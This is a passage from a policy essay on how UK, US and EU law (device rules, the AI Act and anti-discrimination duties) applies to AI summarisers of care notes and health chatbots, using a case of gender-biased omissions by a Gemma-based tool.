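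This resembles the view that developers answer for the uses they can foresee, but misuse and stray outputs "do not inherently introduce new intended purposes". A note-taking tool therefore does not become a medical device just because it once invents a diagnosis. The MHRA also describes its guidance as recommendations, except where it cites a legal requirement.

### Why a biased summary falls outside

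The MHRA does not class a product as a medical device if it only summarises a clinical conversation for a clinician to review, or if it drafts a discharge letter from the patient's record. This is true even if the product is used in a medical setting and the summary is useful to someone making a clinical decision.

A tool that summarises care notes for social workers is therefore almost certainly not a medical device. Medical device law does not require its supplier to show that it treats women and men alike, or to monitor it for bias after selling it. The MHRA leaves products like this outside its guidance and tells healthcare users to consider carefully what they need in order to use them safely. It refers buyers in England to NHS guidance on AI note-taking in health and care settings.

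The MHRA's test also doesn't match the fault Rickman found. The hypothetical summariser escapes regulation partly because it offers nothing "beyond what was discussed during the encounter". The regulator is looking for additions, such as a diagnosis the clinician never mentioned. Gemma's summaries of women instead left diagnoses out, which can mislead a manager just as easily.

The MHRA would have trouble defining a medical device any other way. Every summary leaves things out, and if omission were enough to make software a medical device, any word processor with a summary button might qualify when a doctor used it. The regulator relies instead on the clinician who reviews the draft to catch omissions. This safeguard is weaker when the reviewer is a care manager, because care managers usually weren't at the conversation.

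Social care also fits the legal definition of a medical device poorly. The definition concerns disease, injury, "handicap" and the workings of the body, whereas a care assessment is often about whether someone can wash, cook and get to the shops. Even a tool that recommended how many hours of help someone should get might not count as a medical device, although a lawyer could argue that such help compensates for a disability.

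### Products that outgrow their purpose

In the MHRA's AI Airlock programme, companies and regulators work through how device rules apply to new AI products. In June 2026 the MHRA published *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, which reports the results of a February workshop on intended purpose. Participants came from industry, the NHS, universities and regulators, and their conclusions are not MHRA policy.

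The delegates discussed two real products. TORTUS writes up consultations for clinicians, and its maker has declared it a Class I device. Nu is a health coach from the company Numan, which presents it as a wellness tool and was planning to have it explain users' blood test results. The delegates thought Nu would approach the boundary once it interpreted users' own medical data. They also felt that advice to walk 10,000 steps a day, which is ordinarily about lifestyle, could be medical advice for someone taking obesity medication.

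The delegates thought that a product's actual functions and risks should ultimately decide whether it is a device, and that a stated intent or a simple disclaimer was not enough. They also thought that "You have this disease" suggested a device, while "You may have this disease" did not. A developer could easily get around that test by training a model to say "may" every time, and many patients would probably act the same way whichever phrase they heard.

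The MHRA's July guidance shares the delegates' distrust of disclaimers but still starts from the maker's claims. A test based only on what a product can do would cover more products, but it would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model. If capability alone made something a medical device, Gemma and every other capable language model would be medical devices from the day of their release.

Two of the delegates' worries apply directly to care notes. The first, which the MHRA's workshop report calls a "reliance bias paradox", is that clinicians may stop checking a note-taker's work as it proves accurate, so their review gives less protection against the faults that remain. The second is that makers of non-devices have no duty under device law to monitor their products after sale, although new features can gradually turn a product into a device.

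The delegates suggested that makers publish a "disqualification statement" explaining why a product is not a device and how they keep it from becoming one. The MHRA could not enforce this. A council might still find such a statement useful because it would have to describe what the product does, but it would cover bias only if the maker chose to include it.

### The National Commission's report

British device law is set to change. The MHRA launched an independent commission on AI in healthcare in September 2025, which published its report, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), on 10 September 2026. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission wants an updated definition of a medical device, fines for manufacturers that break the law, and a fix for the known limits of letting manufacturers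 declare their own products Class I. It also treats health equity as a critical part of safety and performance.

The commission would divide responsibility between manufacturers and healthcare providers, and each contract would set out the risk controls that both sides promise. It argues that front-line staff should not be "left carrying the full weight" once a product is in use. This is a sensible response to arrangements like Newcastle's, which rely heavily on staff checks.

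On 6 October the government accepted all 44 recommendations, according to the MHRA's page for the *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Acceptance does not itself change the law, and the new definition could either include summarisers or confirm that they are excluded. techUK, which represents technology companies, had asked the MHRA to avoid unintentionally treating general AI as a medical device. The commission covered healthcare, so its reforms may do little for someone whose council is assessing her need for help at home.

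### The American rules

US law also depends on intended use. A product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. Congress has excluded some software that supports clinicians' decisions, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) updated its guidance on that exclusion in January 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency considers whether the software supports or replaces a professional's judgement, and whether the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. The exclusion does not cover software that advises patients.

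Independent review is a good test for a recommendation. If software suggests a drug because of a blood result, the doctor can look at the result. The test is less useful for summaries. A supplier could link every sentence in Mrs Smith's summary to its source note, and the manager could check each one, but no link would lead to the diagnosis the model left out.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with comments due by 19 October. The paper is neither guidance nor draft guidance. The agency proposes to judge risk by how far the software directs or takes action and how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Software that gives a score for future heart disease and leaves the next step to the reader is lower on the first measure than software that tells someone to go to an emergency department. The FDA is also considering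 whether software for patients is riskier than software for professionals, because patients may be less able to tell when an answer is wrong.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA does not explain which generative AI functions are devices, so a summariser might fall outside the agency's framework altogether. If the framework did apply, a plain summary would seem to rate low on the first scale because it doesn't tell anyone to do anything, but omitting a diagnosis could cause serious harm.

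The FDA is clearer about who must test. The company that makes the finished device has to evaluate it, even if it bought the underlying model from another company. This is close to the view that deployers must validate, except that here the deployer is itself a supplier. Because the model's developer may change it at any time, the FDA asks how device makers should detect such changes, and mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. It also asks how manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and others should share monitoring after release, so nobody yet has a settled duty to monitor the underlying model.

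The FDA suggests only a voluntary step for the developer. A company such as Google or OpenAI could give the agency a file about its model, and device makers could then refer to the file in their own applications with the developer's permission. Small device makers would then not have to extract the information themselves. But Arnold & Porter describe the contents as confidential, so a hospital choosing a product might never see them. Covington mention model cards as one form the information could take, but a card with as little information as Gemma 4's would not help with bias.

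Some companies want manufacturers to have clearer duties. Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, reports that ATA Action, the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, called for manufacturer accountability in comments to the FDA. It also supported change-control plans, under which the FDA approves certain kinds of update in advance. Such a plan could require repeating the bias test whenever the underlying model changes.

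The system works best for a product with a narrow intended use, such as UpDoc, an FDA-cleared AI assistant for people who take insulin. When a product has a single task and a known group of patients, a regulator can ask for evidence about that task and compare the results for women and men. Nobody could assemble equivalent evidence for everything that ChatGPT might tell a patient.

### ChatGPT Health

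In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people upload their health records and ask about them. It is meant to explain test results, clarify medical terms and help users prepare for appointments. OpenAI says it is "designed to support, not replace, medical care" and "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare the same month, with tools for hospitals and insurers as well as for patients. A company with a product like these can no longer say that it never suggested using its model for health, so its defence has to depend on the difference between health information and diagnosis.

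Quincy Martin and Alex Peile rejected that defence in May 2026, in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*. Their argument starts from the evidence the FDA may use to decide what a maker intends. Besides labels and adverts, the agency can consider how the maker designed the product, the circumstances in which it distributes the product, and what it knows about how customers use it.

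OpenAI knows from its own usage figures that people ask ChatGPT health questions. Martin and Peile argue that if the company has not built guardrails to stop people seeking a diagnosis, that is a design choice, and diagnosis is then part of the intended use, whatever the website says. They distinguish ChatGPT Health from older sites such as WebMD because its answers draw on the user's own records. The Airlock delegates made much the same distinction for Nu.

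Martin and Peile's argument is persuasive about what should count as evidence. A company should not be able to design a product for one use and then disclaim that use on its website, and British regulators, who work from a narrower definition, also reject such disclaimers. The argument is weaker when it infers intent from missing guardrails, because Martin and Peile do not test how ChatGPT Health responds when someone asks for a diagnosis. OpenAI could also reply that advising users to see a doctor is a guardrail, if a modest one.

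They also conclude that the FDA "should be obligated" to act, but current law does not oblige it to. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a case about the FDA, the US Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. The FDA can therefore choose not to act even if ChatGPT Health is a device.

There is a reasonable case for not requiring FDA clearance for consumer health chatbots. People will ask chatbots about their health whatever regulators decide. Microsoft alone reports 50 million consumer health questions a day to its Copilot products, according to Digital Health Insights. If the FDA required clearance for products with "health" in the name, companies might drop the name and leave people to ask the ordinary chatbot, which would have fewer protections designed for health questions. Similarly, the Airlock delegates thought strict guardrails on a regulated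 tool might send its users to an unregulated one. Reviews could also keep patients on an older model while a better one waited for approval.

This case is convincing when a chatbot explains what "anaemic" means, but much less so when it reads someone's records and says that a symptom needs no attention, because false reassurance can delay treatment. Martin and Peile note that poorer users have the most reason to accept such an answer, since seeing a doctor costs them money. The FDA's proposed scales would let it treat these two functions differently, which seems better than a single verdict on the whole product.

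Neither outcome would affect Gemma much. Google doesn't sell it as a health product or collect patients' records. Even under Martin and Peile's broad reading, the FDA would have to show that Google intended Gemma for diagnosis or treatment, and summarising notes for a care manager is neither.

### The European AI Act

The EU's AI Act places some duties directly on developers. Since August 2025, the developer of a new general-purpose model has had to document it and give companies that build on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Developers of models that were on the market before then have until August 2027. A supplier could cite this duty when asking the developer what it knows about bias, although the Act does not require a test like Rickman's.

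Open-source models are largely exempt from these documentation duties unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Gemma 4, which has an Apache 2.0 licence, is probably exempt. The developer of a hosted model may therefore owe its customers more information than the developer of an open-weight one.

The EU AI Act sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess whether someone qualifies for essential services. The company that provides such a system must manage foreseeable risks and examine its data for bias. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. A public body must also assess the effect on people's rights before using the system. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European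 Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

A summariser might avoid the high-risk category because the Act makes an exception for software that only does preparatory work for an assessment. The exception does not apply if the software materially influences the decision, and nobody has measured how much summaries of care notes do so. If a supplier argued that the manager makes the decision, a critic could reply that the manager bases it on the summary.

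Under the Act, a customer who puts a general system to a high-risk use its provider did not intend becomes the provider in law and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must still cooperate and hand over necessary information, unless it has "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A stated limit on use can therefore relieve a developer of that duty under EU law, but it has to be a clear exclusion made in advance. A remark that the company never suggested the use would probably not be enough.

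English councils are outside the EU, so the Act would apply to the product in Mrs Smith's case only if its supplier also sold it in the EU.

### Duties not to discriminate

Anti-discrimination law covers how an organisation treats people, so it can apply to a summariser that is not a medical device. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 forbids service providers and public bodies to discriminate by sex, age, disability, race and other characteristics. If a council gave Mrs Smith less care than a man with the same needs because a model had described her needs more vaguely, the council could not defend itself by saying that it meant no harm, because direct discrimination does not require a bad motive. She would still have difficulty proving that the summary made a difference.

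The Act applies to developers only in limited cases. A company that offers a chatbot directly to the British public is itself providing a service. It is also unlawful to knowingly help someone else to discriminate, but a court would probably need much more than the release of a general-purpose model to find that a developer had done this, at least before anyone had told the developer about the fault.

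In the United States, section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination based on race, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applied this ban to tools that support decisions about patients, including AI. From May 2025 a hospital had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of its tools use characteristics such as sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. These duties fall on the hospital, and a developer does not acquire them merely because a hospital uses its model.

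| Law | Does it reach the model's developer? | Does it reach the deployer? |
|---|---|---|
| UK device law | Only if it gives the model a medical purpose | Yes, if it sells a product with a medical purpose |
| US device law | Only if it intends a medical use, which design and known use can help to show | Yes, if it makes a product for such a use |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but with lighter duties for open-source models | Yes for high-risk uses, once those rules apply |
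| UK Equality Act | Mainly for services it offers the public itself | Yes |
| US section 1557 | Only if it receives federal health funding | Yes, if it receives such funding |

British public bodies must also have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The Court of Appeal applied this duty to bought-in software in *Bridges* (2020), a case about live facial recognition. South Wales Police had used the software without taking reasonable steps to find out whether it was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer would not disclose its training data, for commercial reasons. The court found that the police had breached their duty, although nobody had proved that the software was biased. It also held that a public body cannot delegate this duty.

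A council that bought a note summariser without asking about bias would be in a similar position, and a developer's disclaimer would not help it. It might have less excuse than the police did, because if the product ran on Gemma, the council could download the model and run Rickman's published code without Google's help.
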